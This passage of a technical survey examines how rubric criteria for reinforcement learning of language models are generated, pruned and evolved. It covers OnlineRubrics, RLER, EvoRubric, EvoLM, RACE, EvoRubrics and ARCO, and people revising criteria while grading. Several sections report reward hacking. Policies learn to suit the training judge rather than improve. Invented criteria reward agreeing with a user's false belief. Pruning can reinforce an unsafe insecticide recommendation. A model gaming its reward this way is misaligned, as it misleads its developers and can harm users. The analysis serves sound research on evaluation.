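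The Arena-Hard score rose from 52.4 to 56.5. GPT-4.1 judged that test, and the closely related GPT-4.1-mini judged the training answers, so the two may favour the same kinds of answers. The rise on GPQA-Diamond, from 36.2 to 38.1, does not depend on a judge, but that test has only 198 questions, so the difference is about four more correct answers. The results are reported without margins of error.

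The universal criteria came closer to OnlineRubrics than the headline figures suggest. They lowered the ordinary win rate on AlpacaEval, but their corrected score of 30.3 is almost the same as that of OnlineRubrics. OnlineRubrics has a clearer lead on Arena-Hard.

Criteria drawn from single answers raised the average score against human rubrics from 39.2 to 40.9 on 332 science prompts that Rezaei and colleagues had kept out of training, close to the 41.5 that OnlineRubrics reached. But the model trained with these criteria did worse on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test, than it had before training.

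In this comparison, the generator that used single answers received only those of the original model, not those the policy produced during training. OnlineRubrics may therefore have done better because it compared answers in pairs, because it used more recent answers, or both.

### New criteria can be broader than the old ones

Criteria written after reading the policy's answers are not necessarily more specific. The task in one science prompt is to give an economical way to make a particular ring-shaped hydrocarbon from glyoxal, a common laboratory chemical, and to describe the hazards involved. The human rubric has 20 criteria, many of them concrete. It awards 5 points for a valid step that forms a six-membered ring and deducts 10 for a geometrically impossible structure.

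OnlineRubrics added 13 criteria when the control was the original model. Several would suit almost any laboratory question. These require a clear step-by-step procedure, a concise answer and one language throughout. Others require reaction monitoring, a purification strategy, advice on larger-scale production and an economic analysis, which are hard to fit into a concise answer.

The additions are worth 43 points and the positive criteria that people wrote are worth 51, so nearly half of the available points depend on criteria that no person had checked. Some additions also duplicate human criteria. For example, the human rubric gives 5 points for starting from glyoxal, and a new criterion gives 4 more for much the same thing. The merging step would not catch this, because it compares the new criteria only with one another.

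Rezaei and colleagues also grouped all the new criteria from the experiment by theme. Common themes included reproducibility, practicality and resistance to gaming, as in "The response avoids over-specification and over-enumeration". Each of these criteria is attached to one prompt but leaves much to the judge's discretion. They may have helped on general benchmarks because they reward qualities that are useful in answers to many prompts.

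### Keeping criteria in a buffer

A model that checks DR Tulu's reports from memory may not know the facts, so RLER gives the rubric generator material to read. For most prompts, a model wrote the first criteria after a web search, as described earlier. The other 4,000 or so of the roughly 9,000 prompts came with rubrics from the dataset of Gunjal and colleagues, and RLER used those instead. These first criteria are persistent, meaning RLER never prunes them.

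At each step the policy writes eight reports. The generator, GPT-4.1, reads all eight, along with the searches behind them and the current criteria, then writes up to five new criteria. Positive criteria reward strengths, including relevant facts found in a report, while negative criteria penalise faults, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look accurate. The judge marks every criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and the new criteria count towards the reward immediately.

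RLER then prunes the new criteria, along with any left from earlier visits to the same prompt. It calculates the standard deviation of the eight marks on each criterion and drops any criterion whose marks are all the same. Of the rest, it keeps the five with the highest standard deviations in a buffer for the next time the prompt comes up.

Shao and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a deliberately poor rubric. They trained Qwen3-8B on a single prompt asking for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation (giving a model documents to draw on). The only initial criterion was that the survey should mention the first paper to propose the technique. Some answers contained Python code instead of a survey, which the static rubric did nothing to discourage. With RLER, the generator wrote negative criteria about irrelevant code, and fewer answers contained it as training went on.

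They also measured how concrete the criteria were by counting those that assert a fact, such as "mentions benchmarks A and B" rather than "discusses benchmarks". When a model wrote criteria without searching, 22 per cent asserted a fact, compared with 56 per cent of the initial criteria written after a search and 52 per cent of those added during training. The concreteness seems to have come from the search, since the criteria added during training were no more concrete than the initial ones.

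A model with web access found no errors in the factual claims of the criteria added during training, but it had been told not to mark down claims it could not verify. Searching also doesn't always protect against a common mistake, since a search about limewater could easily return the STEM Learning page.

### What the buffer forgets

Suppose that four rollouts answer the earlier prompt about yellowing basil, and that the buffer holds two criteria instead of five.

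| Criterion | A | B | C | D | Standard deviation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests only treatments that are safe on edible leaves | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Dropped |
| Explains how wet soil harms roots | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | Kept |
| Mentions lack of nitrogen as another possible cause | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 | Kept |
| States how often to water | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.35 | Dropped |

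The criterion about safe treatments is a safeguard, so dropping it does no harm until an answer violates it. Suppose the prompt comes up again and three answers each meet one of the two remaining criteria, which carry equal weight. A fourth meets both but recommends an insecticide that is unsafe on food. The first three score 0.5 and the fourth scores 1. The fourth therefore gets an advantage of +1.73, and training makes that dangerous answer more likely.

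A persistent safeguard would have prevented this if it carried enough weight. If its weight equals that of the other two criteria combined, the three safe answers score 0.75 and the dangerous one scores 0.5, which gives the dangerous answer an advantage of −1.73.

The generator could also detect the insecticide recommendation and write a negative criterion in time for the same update. But it would have to find one bad recommendation among eight answers, which is harder when each answer is a long report. Even then, the buffer might not keep the new criterion. Scores for a fault in one report out of eight have a standard deviation of 0.33, compared with 0.5 for a feature that half the reports share. The buffer can therefore keep a criterion about a common difference in style over one about a rare but serious error.

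The criteria in the buffer can also be old. DR Tulu's final run lasted 4,000 steps and went through the prompts about 14.5 times, so each prompt came up roughly every 275 steps. When a prompt comes up again, the criteria in its buffer are the ones that best separated the answers of a much earlier policy. The generator adds new criteria at each visit, which partly makes up for this.

Unlike OnlineRubrics and RLER, *SibylSense* (2026) also looks for faults that have not yet appeared in the policy's answers. It keeps the rubric generator's parameters fixed and gives the generator a memory of useful criteria, favouring those that separate reference answers from the policy's own. Between rounds of tuning this memory, it trains a policy to exploit gaps in the current rubric and uses the resulting answers to develop new criteria. On two open-ended tasks, training with these rubrics gave better results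 than training with static ones. The method needs reference answers, which many open-ended prompts lack.

### What evolving criteria added to DR Tulu

Over 2,500 training steps, Shao and colleagues compared full RLER with a version that used only the persistent criteria. Without the evolving criteria, the average score on HealthBench, SQAv2 and DeepResearchBench was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened during training. Both versions beat a run with random rewards, so the effect of training on any reward does not fully explain their gains.

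Judging noise is unlikely to explain a 2-point gap. When Shao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mark the same answers twice, the HealthBench and ResearchQA averages changed by less than 0.3. Differences between training runs could matter more, but the comparison includes no repeated runs. Shao and colleagues attribute the widening gap to new knowledge that the policy finds and that is then added to the criteria. The gap would also widen if the static criteria stopped separating better answers from worse ones.

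The evolving criteria account for only a small part of DR Tulu's overall improvement. Reinforcement learning raised its average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6 over 4,000 steps. The evolving criteria contributed about 2 points, and although the measures are not identical, that leaves most of the gain to the initial criteria and the other rewards. The reward for accurate citations was not responsible for the improvement between steps 650 and 1,300, because switching it off for that period left the average slightly higher, at 61.2 instead of 60.6.

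The 8-billion-parameter policy might simply have been learning from GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which are stronger models. To test this, Shao and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, the model they had built DR Tulu from, as both judge and rubric generator.

| After 1,000 steps | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 53.9 |
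| GPT models judge and write criteria | 85.8 | 42.2 | 70.2 | 40.1 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-8B judges and writes criteria | 85.3 | 39.7 | 69.2 | 39.1 | 58.3 |

The average gain was 4.4 points with Qwen3-8B, the weaker generator, and 5.7 with the GPT models. Almost all of the gain with Qwen3-8B came from SQAv2, where half the marks are for citations. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain was 0.8 points with Qwen3-8B and 2.3 with the GPT models. Qwen3-8B was also at a disadvantage because its limited context let it read only the final reports, not the searches behind them. Shao and colleagues did not run Qwen3-8B with static criteria, so the experiment does not show whether a weak generator's additions help at all.

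Shao and colleagues found that a higher training reward did not reliably mean a better model. They trained one policy from Qwen3-8B without first showing it example reports. It earned a higher training reward than a policy that had learned from examples, but scored far lower on the benchmarks. They suspect that the first policy learned to suit the training judge, since the benchmarks use different judges and criteria. Among runs from the same starting model, reward and benchmark scores usually rose together.

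### A second comparison, with weaker generators

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared static and evolving rubrics more carefully in *EvoRubric*, a method unrelated to *EvoRubrics*. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on medical, writing and science prompts, and ran each main comparison three times. GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model, judged the training answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the test answers. Because the two judges come from different companies, a policy that had only learned to score well with the first would probably improve less when scored by the second.

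| Criteria during training | Five benchmarks, 8B | Five benchmarks, 14B | HealthBench, 8B | LLMEval-Med, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48.30 | 54.53 | 34.19 | 49.25 |
| Static, written by the starting model | 52.90 | 59.05 | 38.89 | 52.95 |
| Evolving, untrained generator of the same size | 53.19 | 59.07 | 39.53 | 51.73 |
| Evolving, GPT-4.1 as generator | – | – | 42.25 | 52.92 |
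| EvoRubric | 56.28 | 61.13 | 45.13 | 53.75 |

Evolving criteria generated by an untrained model of the same size as the policy added 0.29 points to the 8-billion-parameter model's average score and 0.02 to the larger model's. On LLMEval-Med, a Chinese medical benchmark, the smaller model did worse than with static criteria. GPT-4.1 was a better generator, raising the HealthBench score by 3.4 points over the static rubric, though the LLMEval-Med score did not change.

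Starting with better criteria helped about as much as adding new ones. With a static rubric written by experts, the HealthBench score was 41.83, close to the 42.25 reached when GPT-4.1 added criteria to the small model's rubric. Using EvoRubric to evolve the expert rubric raised the score further, to 44.64.

In EvoRubric, the policy writes the answers and the criteria, and training makes it better at both. For each prompt, it writes eight answers and four candidate sets of criteria. A frozen copy of the starting model rejects criteria that are false, redundant or impossible to check. The policy then earns a reward for criteria that pass this screen and distinguish between the answers, and for sets that rank the answers much as the other sets do. Guan and colleagues note that agreement between sets does not show that a criterion is correct. Up to ten criteria per prompt carry over to later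 visits, and a criterion can drop out once every answer meets it, because it no longer distinguishes between them.

The method can produce more concrete criteria. For a prompt about storing insulin, the initial rubric gave 28 days as the general limit for opened insulin at room temperature. One of the policy's answers included a limit of up to 56 days for insulin degludec. EvoRubric then added a criterion, worth 7 points, for giving different limits for different types of insulin.

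In a blind comparison of final answers to 50 medical prompts, people preferred EvoRubric's answers 48 per cent of the time and those of the model trained with GPT-4.1's criteria 38 per cent of the time. The rest were ties. EvoRubric's answers were more concise and relevant, but were more often the less complete answer.

### How false criteria build up

The limewater mistake came from an invented example, but Guan and colleagues found similar mistakes in training. Three annotators experienced with medical rubrics checked the criteria that EvoRubric kept for 20 medical prompts. They also checked a version of the 8-billion-parameter model trained without the screen.

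| Share of kept criteria that were invalid | After 1 pass | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the screen | 1% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| Without the screen | 12% | 24% | 33% | 39% |

Without the screen, 16 per cent of the final criteria contained factual or medical errors, such as rewarding an answer for agreeing with a user's false belief. Others repeated existing criteria or rewarded irrelevant formatting and length. The screen removed most of these, but the share of invalid criteria rose even with it in place.

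Invalid criteria affected scores on the two medical benchmarks very differently. Without the screen, the model scored 43.13 on HealthBench, still far above the static rubric's 38.89, but it scored 47.81 on LLMEval-Med, lower than before any training. Someone who looked only at HealthBench would have concluded that the criteria were working well.

The screen agreed with the annotators on 78.5 per cent of criteria for the smaller model and 81.2 per cent for the larger one. The screen is a copy of the model that the policy started from, so the two are likely to share many factual errors. If that model had wrongly learned that only carbon dioxide turns limewater milky, the policy could write a criterion based on that error and the screen would probably approve it.

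## Training a model to write the criteria

Guan and colleagues found that criteria written by an untrained 8-billion-parameter model added almost nothing to a static rubric, while those written by GPT-4.1 were more useful. A developer who doesn't want to depend on a stronger model can train a small one to write better criteria. Training needs a reward, but there is no correct rubric to compare against, so most methods reward something a program can measure, such as how far apart the rubric scores two answers.

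### A reward for separating answers

*EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trained a single Qwen3-8B model to write both answers and rubrics. The model learns to answer prompts for 50 steps, with rewards based on its own rubrics, then learns to write rubrics for 50 steps, alternating between the two for 1,000 steps. The judge is a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, which stays frozen.

In a rubric-writing step, each prompt comes with two answers, one of which counts as better. The generator sees only the prompt and writes eight rubrics for it. The judge scores both answers against each rubric, and the rubric earns the reward

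$$R = 0.7\,(s^+ - s^-) + 0.3\,F$$

Here $s^+$ is the score of the answer that counts as better, and $s^-$ is the score of the other. $F$ is 1 if the rubric has a valid format and 0 if not. A valid rubric must be readable by a program and have at least two criteria, with positive weights that add up to roughly 1. GRPO then compares the rewards of the eight rubrics, as it compares the scores of answers.

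The table shows four invented rubrics for the prompt about yellowing basil, treated as a complete group.

| Rubric | Score of "better" answer | Score of "worse" answer | Valid format | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | yes | 0.58 | +1.44 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | yes | 0.30 | +0.03 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.5 | no | 0.28 | −0.08 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.9 | yes | 0.02 | −1.39 |

Rubric C separates the two answers as well as A does, but its format is invalid. A valid format adds as much reward as a score gap of 0.43, so C gets a slightly lower reward than a valid rubric that gives both answers the same score. Rubric D gives the higher score to the answer labelled worse. Training makes rubrics like D less likely, even if the label is wrong and D is right.

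OnlineRubrics and RLER give their generators the policy's answers. Li and colleagues' generator works without them, so it has to learn which kinds of criteria tend to distinguish the policy's answers from one another. Its advantage is that it can write a rubric for a new prompt before the policy has answered it.

### Treating later answers as better

The reward depends on knowing which answer is better, and Li and colleagues use no human labels. They tried three ways of making pairs from the policy's own answers:

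- **Temporal contrast** pairs a current answer with one that the policy gave to the same question 20 to 100 steps earlier. The current answer counts as better.
- **Inferred question** has the policy read an answer, guess which question it was meant for, and answer that guess. The original answer counts as better.
- **Rubric-conditioned** has the policy answer once with the rubric in its prompt and once without. The answer written with the rubric counts as better.

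The paper describes a mixture of all three as the default, but its main results come from temporal contrast alone. That version produced the best policy, averaging 69.3 on twelve benchmarks, compared with 68.6 for each of the other two and 67.8 for the mixture.

Temporal contrast assumes that the policy is improving. Suppose it instead starts adding a long list of fertilisers to its answers about basil, so that only recent answers contain one. A rubric that rewards thorough treatment advice scores the recent answer higher than the older one and gets a positive reward, while a rubric that rewards brevity gets a negative one. The generator learns to write rubrics that reward thorough treatment advice, and these raise the policy's reward for its fertiliser lists. Random differences between old and new answers would mostly cancel out over many prompts, but a consistent change would not. Li and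 colleagues did not test this inference from the reward. If it is right, temporal contrast reinforces any lasting change in the policy's answers, whether or not it is an improvement.

The policy may not have improved much in the second half of training. When Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same 50-step schedule, the policy's average on five benchmarks was 60.8 at step 500 and 61.0 at step 1,000. These benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so the policy's answers may still have improved in other ways.

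### How the wording changed

Li and colleagues examined the rubrics that their generator wrote for 100 fixed prompts. A "bare label" is a criterion of 40 characters or fewer.

| Generator | Criteria per rubric | Mean length in characters | Bare labels | Criteria with an expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 57 | 21.9% | 6.9% |
| Untrained GPT-4.1 | 5.9 | 73 | 3.6% | 7.5% |
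| EvoLM, step 100 | 3.7 | 59 | 23.5% | 6.9% |
| EvoLM, step 500 | 4.0 | 84 | 3.0% | 9.6% |
| EvoLM, step 1,000 | 3.0 | 112 | 0.3% | 19.3% |

One prompt asks for a summary that uses the word "innovation" at least twice in each paragraph and avoids "obsolete" and "manual". The untrained model wrote criteria such as "Keyword Frequency", which left the judge to work out which word was meant and how often it should appear. The trained generator specified the words and the required number of uses. Criteria for more subjective prompts also became more concrete with training. For a user overwhelmed by dread, the trained generator's criterion about coping strategies listed grounding techniques, self-compassion and professional help as examples.

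The measure of bare labels is crude because it relies on length. "Provides the correct maximum area (144)" has 39 characters, so it counts as a bare label even though it states the exact answer. But the example prompts show the same trend as the statistics, so the change is probably real.

Training a generator does not always make its criteria more concrete. Li and colleagues also ran the method from *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, which rewards criteria partly for correlating with correct final answers. With this method, the share of criteria that were bare labels rose from 15 to 28 per cent.

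The generator's instructions also affect the number of criteria it writes. When Li and colleagues asked for 5 to 10 criteria instead of 2 to 5, and did not suggest giving one of them most of the weight, the rubrics grew from about 5 criteria to 11. The share of criteria that included an expected value rose only from 5 to 7 per cent.

### Why separating answers is not enough

The reward favours criteria that separate the two answers in the expected direction, which may not be the criteria that matter most. Li and colleagues' earlier example, finding the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, shows both the appeal and the danger of such criteria. The untrained model wrote five criteria worth 0.2 each, for the perimeter formula, the area formula, the method, the final value and the explanation. The trained generator gave 0.8 to a single criterion, that the answer is 144, with 0.15 for correct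 use of the formulas and 0.05 for an explanation.

Suppose two answers are identical except that one reaches 144 and the other makes a slip in the last line and gives 140. The untrained model's rubric separates them by 0.2 and the trained generator's by 0.8, so the second rubric earns a much larger reward. The concrete criterion also suits a small judge, which may be unable to follow a proof but can look for a number.

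The reward doesn't check that 144 is correct. The number comes from the generator, which has no answer key and is the same model as the policy. On a harder problem, the generator might write a wrong number, and the judge would separate the answers just as cleanly. If the policy increasingly gave that same wrong number, later answers would match the criterion more often than earlier ones, and the generator would be rewarded for its mistake. This is also an inference, but it follows from using one model for both roles.

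This rubric's design came more from the generator's instructions than from training. For questions with a short, checkable answer, the instructions suggest a "dealbreaker" criterion that states the expected answer and has a weight such as 0.8. The rubric already included 144 at step 100, and training mostly added detail about where the number came from.

A reward for separating answers can also remove criteria that matter. Another prompt asks for a 500-word article in three titled sections, with set numbers of anecdotes, quotations and hypothetical scenarios. At step 100, the rubric gave the word limit a weight of 0.1. At step 1,000, it had three long criteria about the sections and their contents, and none about length. This may be because the judge, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, probably cannot count 500 words reliably, so a length criterion would add noise to the scores without separating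 the answers.

### What the policy gained

After 500 updates, the policy averaged 69.3 on the twelve benchmarks with EvoLM's rubrics, 67.5 with rubrics from the untrained Qwen3-8B and 66.7 with rubrics from GPT-4.1. Two coding benchmarks account for the entire lead over the untrained Qwen3-8B. On the other ten, the policy averaged 67.7 with EvoLM's rubrics and 67.8 with the untrained model's. On AlpacaEval, the only benchmark of open-ended writing, it scored 42.2 with EvoLM's rubrics and 45.9 with the untrained model's.

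Even the overall lead of less than 2 points could be partly luck. Li and colleagues tried judges of six sizes, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, and found no consistent benefit from a larger or smaller judge. Yet the policy's average varied between 66.5 and 69.3, a spread of 2.8 points, which is larger than the lead.

The experiment with the format term is also hard to interpret. Every version of the generator started with more than 85 per cent of its rubrics valid, and this share fell without the format term.

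| Reward for the generator | Valid rubrics at step 1,000 | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if the "better" answer scores higher, otherwise 0 | 23% | 69.5 |
| Size of the gap | 67% | 66.9 |
| Size of the gap plus the format term | 99% | 69.3 |

The format term keeps the rubrics well formed, and Li and colleagues consider it essential. Yet the policy did slightly better with the reward that left only 23 per cent of the rubrics valid. The judge reads a rubric as ordinary text, so one that fails the format check, for example because its weights add up to 1.2, may still be a usable guide. Alternatively, scores on these benchmarks may depend little on the rubrics. A run with random rewards, like the one Shao and colleagues included for DR Tulu, would help distinguish these explanations.

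### A second run with the same schedule

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same policy model and fixed 50-step phases. Every 200 steps, they checked the rubrics for the same 100 prompts and counted the groups that had collapsed.

| Measure | Step 200 | Step 400 | Step 600 | Step 800 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid rubrics | 70% | 87% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| Bare labels | 9% | 4% | 5% | 10% | 12% |
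| Rubrics with redundant criteria | 28% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 23% |
| Collapsed groups | 32% | 27% | 27% | 29% | 44% |

Unlike in the run Li and colleagues reported, the criteria did not become steadily more concrete. The share of bare labels halved by step 400 and then tripled, and the share of valid rubrics fell after step 600. The final criteria averaged 60 characters, compared with 112 in the original run. The rubric for the rectangle problem required the correct maximum area but did not give its value, 144. The two runs may have differed in some detail, such as the generator's instructions, but the result shows that alternating between answers and rubrics does not guarantee increasingly concrete criteria.

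Better-formed rubrics did not prevent collapse either. Between steps 200 and 600, the share of valid rubrics rose by 29 percentage points, while the share of collapsed groups fell by only 5. The later jump from 29 to 44 per cent is hard to dismiss as chance, though it comes from one checkpoint and 100 prompts.

Collapse wastes computing time even when the trainer discards the affected groups. Li and colleagues keep sampling until they have 64 prompts whose scores vary. This takes about 88 prompts if 27 per cent of groups collapse, and about 114 if 44 per cent do.

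### Changing the rubric only when it fails

A fixed schedule trains the generator at set times whether or not the rubrics need to change. Chen and colleagues' alternative, RACE, responds to the scores. When a group's scores vary enough, the policy learns from them as usual. When the scores are nearly equal, RACE uses the check described earlier to see whether the answers themselves differ. It discards groups of near-copies, because no rubric could separate them usefully. If the answers differ, it saves the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as practice material for the generator.

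RACE also controls when training switches between the two tasks. It tracks the share of groups with scores that are both high and nearly equal, and starts training the generator when a running average of this share passes a threshold, initially 40 per cent. It returns to training the policy when the generator's reward stops improving. RACE adjusts the thresholds during training to keep policy phases near 25 steps and generator phases near 12. The policy phases averaged 27 steps in the first half of training and 21 in the second, as one would expect if rubrics stop distinguishing between responses sooner when the policy is stronger.

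The generator's reward compares the new gap between the two saved answers with the old one:

$$R = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{s^+ - s^-}{\max(|m|,\ 0.05)},\ -1,\ 1\right)$$

The old gap is $m$, and clipping keeps the reward between −1 and 1. Suppose the old rubric scored two answers 0.84 and 0.80. A new rubric earns a reward of 1 if it scores the first answer at least 0.05 higher than the second, and −1 if it scores the second at least 0.05 higher than the first.

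This reward has a weakness similar to that of temporal contrast. The old rubric has just failed to separate the answers properly, yet the small difference in its scores determines which answer counts as better. If the judge scored the first answer 0.04 higher because of its bullet points, the generator learns to write rubrics that widen this gap.

RACE averaged 73.0 across eight benchmarks, and EvoLM averaged 71.3. RACE scored higher on all eight and used 200 rubric updates, compared with EvoLM's 500. But Chen and colleagues took EvoLM's scores from published results, so the training setups may have differed in other ways. Their own variants of RACE offer a cleaner comparison.

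| Version of RACE | Average on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Full method | 73.0 |
| Thresholds stay fixed | 72.1 |
| Phases of random length | 71.4 |
| Phases of 50 steps | 71.3 |
| Generator practises on random prompts | 71.4 |
| Policy also learns from the groups normally set aside | 70.8 |
| Shorter target phases (10 and 5 steps) | 71.4 |
| Lower target for groups set aside (10% instead of 20%) | 71.4 |

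The last two rows show the full method with one setting changed. Each change lowers the score by 1.6 points, about as much as removing a major component. The advantage therefore depends on careful tuning, and a developer with a different model or set of prompts might not find the right settings. All eight benchmarks also have answers that a program can check, so they provide no direct evidence about open-ended tasks, which are the main reason for using rubrics.

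RACE kept collapse from rising, but about 24 per cent of groups still collapsed near the start of training and 22 per cent near the end. Averaged over all groups, the standard deviation of the scores still fell from 0.073 to 0.064. These figures come from training prompts, so they are not strictly comparable with the 27 to 44 per cent in the repeat of EvoLM.

### What holds the generator in place

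EvoLM and RACE use the policy's own history or an earlier rubric to judge which answer is better. Other methods use outside information. Rubric-ARM (Xu and colleagues) uses preference labels, which mark which of two answers is better. *EvoRubrics* uses rubrics written by physicians. *ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses questions with known answers and penalises the generator for moving away from its starting language.

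| Method | What it trains | When the generator learns | What holds the generator in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoLM | Policy and generator, as one model | Every other 50-step phase | Frozen judge, later answers as "better", format term |
| RACE | Policy and generator, as one model | When scores are high and nearly equal | Frozen judge, order of answers under the old rubric |
| Rubric-ARM | Generator and judge | In turn with the judge | Preference labels |
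| EvoRubrics | Policy and generator, as separate additions to one model | At every step | Frozen judge, physicians' rubrics |
| ARCO | Policy, and a second model that writes and applies criteria | On the same answers as the policy | Known answers, penalty on changes in wording |

Preference labels have the advantage that the policy cannot change them, but they describe answers collected in advance, so a generator trained on them may miss faults that a new policy develops later. Li and colleagues froze the published Rubric-ARM generator and judge and used them to train Qwen3-8B. The policy averaged 67.5 on their twelve benchmarks, the same as with rubrics from an untrained Qwen3-8B. This tests how well the finished generator and judge transfer to a new policy, but not how well they would work if training continued.

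EvoRubrics adds two small sets of trainable parameters to one base model, one for answering prompts (the policy) and one for writing rubrics (the generator). At every step, the policy writes four answers to a prompt and the generator writes four rubrics. A frozen judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores every answer against every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score across the four rubrics, which limits the effect of one bad rubric.

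The generator's reward gives equal weight to the standard deviation of the scores, the variety of the criteria, the rubric's similarity to the physicians' rubric, and the rubric's usefulness for revising answers. To measure usefulness, the policy revises its answers with the generated rubric, and the judge checks how much they improve by the physicians' standard.

The physicians' rubrics are important because the standard deviation of the scores doesn't depend on which answers score higher. A rubric that reversed the order of the answers but kept the gaps between their scores would produce the same standard deviation. Rewarding a generator only for spreading out the scores would therefore not train it to write rubrics that score good answers above bad ones.

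Even with the physicians' rubrics, the generator sometimes gave a criterion the wrong sign. One question is about the danger signs of severe throat swelling. A rubric generated during training deducts 6 points if the answer gives clear instructions on when to seek emergency care, and 7 if it lists specific signs such as stridor, a harsh breathing sound. Both criteria may separate answers well, but they penalise information a patient needs. The generator was told to write roughly equal numbers of positive and negative criteria, which may have encouraged it to penalise good advice.

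*EvoRubrics* also reports results for a 4-billion-parameter policy when the generator had no physicians' rubrics to learn from. HealthBench Hard is the difficult part of HealthBench, RaR-Medicine has medical questions with model-written rubrics, and FollowBench has instructions with several constraints.

| Policy | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.5 | 56.0 | 47.8 |
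| Static physicians' rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |
| EvoRubrics without physicians' rubrics | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

Without the physicians' rubrics, the policy kept most of its gain on HealthBench Hard, which resembles the training data, but scored far below the untrained model on the other two tests. The policy trained directly on static physicians' rubrics fell by a similar amount, so expert criteria alone do not prevent the drop. Each result comes from a single run, and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the answers in both training and testing.

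ARCO trains agents that answer a question by making several searches. A second model writes three criteria for each search or final answer and scores that action against them, so it is both the generator and the judge. It first learns from rubrics and scores by GPT-5.4, then continues to learn alongside the policy. In simplified form, it minimises

$$\Big(\sum_t s_t - R\Big)^2 + \lambda\, D$$

The score of action $t$ is $s_t$, and $R$ is 1 if the agent's final answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. $D$ measures how far the model's wording has moved from that of a frozen copy made after the initial training, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on $D$. If three actions score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the final answer is correct, the scores total 0.6 instead of 1, so training pushes them up.

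Tian and colleagues include the penalty because the model could otherwise fill its rubrics with meaningless text that happened to produce convenient scores. Their reasoning is plausible, but they did not run an ablation without the penalty, so they do not show how much it helps.

The penalty keeps the wording of the criteria close to where it started, but the part of the model that produces the scores can still change. A criterion such as "searches for the right person" could therefore keep its wording while its score came to depend on something else, which would be semantic drift. The known answers limit this only loosely, because they fix the total score but not how it is divided among the actions.

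ARCO's scores predict success much better for final answers than for searches. Tian and colleagues tested how well the score of a single action distinguished successful attempts from failed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The results were 0.82 to 0.87 for final answers and 0.58 to 0.65 for searches. A search can be sensible even if the agent later fails, so a perfect result for searches was never possible. But the link to success is weak enough that many search scores may not reflect the written criteria.

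Generating new criteria for each action still helped the agent. With Qwen3-4B as the policy, it answered 42.8 per cent of questions correctly on HotpotQA, whose questions each require two facts, compared with 38.0 per cent when the same three criteria applied to every action. That is 24 more correct answers out of 500. On a similar benchmark, 2WikiMultiHopQA, it gave only 7 more correct answers.

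## People who revise criteria as they grade

Language models write the new criteria in the methods described so far, but people who grade answers by hand also revise their criteria, often partway through. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They describe a circular problem, in which people need criteria to grade answers but work out those criteria by grading. If they are right, nobody can finish a rubric before reading some answers. That is a strong argument for evolving rubrics, although changing a criterion during grading does not necessarily improve it.

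### What happened when developers graded

Shankar and colleagues noticed the problem while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers check a language model's output automatically. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests yes-or-no criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several checks for each criterion, either as Python code or as instructions for a judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks sample outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the check for each criterion that agrees best with those marks.

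Nine practitioners tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. They started with a task in which GPT-3.5 Turbo had to pick out up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence, without extracting hashtags. Eight participants were pleased with the criteria that GPT-4 suggested. But five of those eight wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had.

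Two participants, for example, had a criterion that the extracted entities should be proper nouns. At first they failed any output with even one entity that wasn't a proper noun. After reading more outputs, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

Some outputs listed "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike", and one participant had to rethink whether that was acceptable. Another wanted Nike left out altogether, while a third wanted it included without the hash symbol. EvalGen gave the second and third participants the same check, which tested for a hash symbol and so suited only the third.

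When a criterion changes, earlier grades may no longer fit it. Several participants went back and changed theirs. Another twice marked an output as bad without believing it was, just to be consistent with earlier grades. Such grades don't show that the participant's view has changed, and EvalGen then uses them to choose its checks.

Shankar and colleagues cite research on Gradescope, a marking tool, which found that teachers also often update a marking scheme to cover common errors as they work through assignments. Shankar and colleagues doubt that grading for longer would settle the criteria, because the criteria depend on the outputs, and a new model produces new outputs. Their sessions were too short to test this. If they are right, training is a particularly hard case because the policy changes at every step.

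### Discovery or overfitting

Criteria may drift because grading helps people discover what they want. The hashtag example fits this interpretation well, because the prompt left a question open and the participant had not thought about it until they saw an output that involved it. Alternatively, people may fit their criteria to the answers in front of them, much as an overfitted model learns the quirks of its training data. The proper-noun example is consistent with both interpretations. The two participants may have realised that their rule was unreasonably strict, or they may have lowered their standard to one that GPT-3.5 Turbo could meet.

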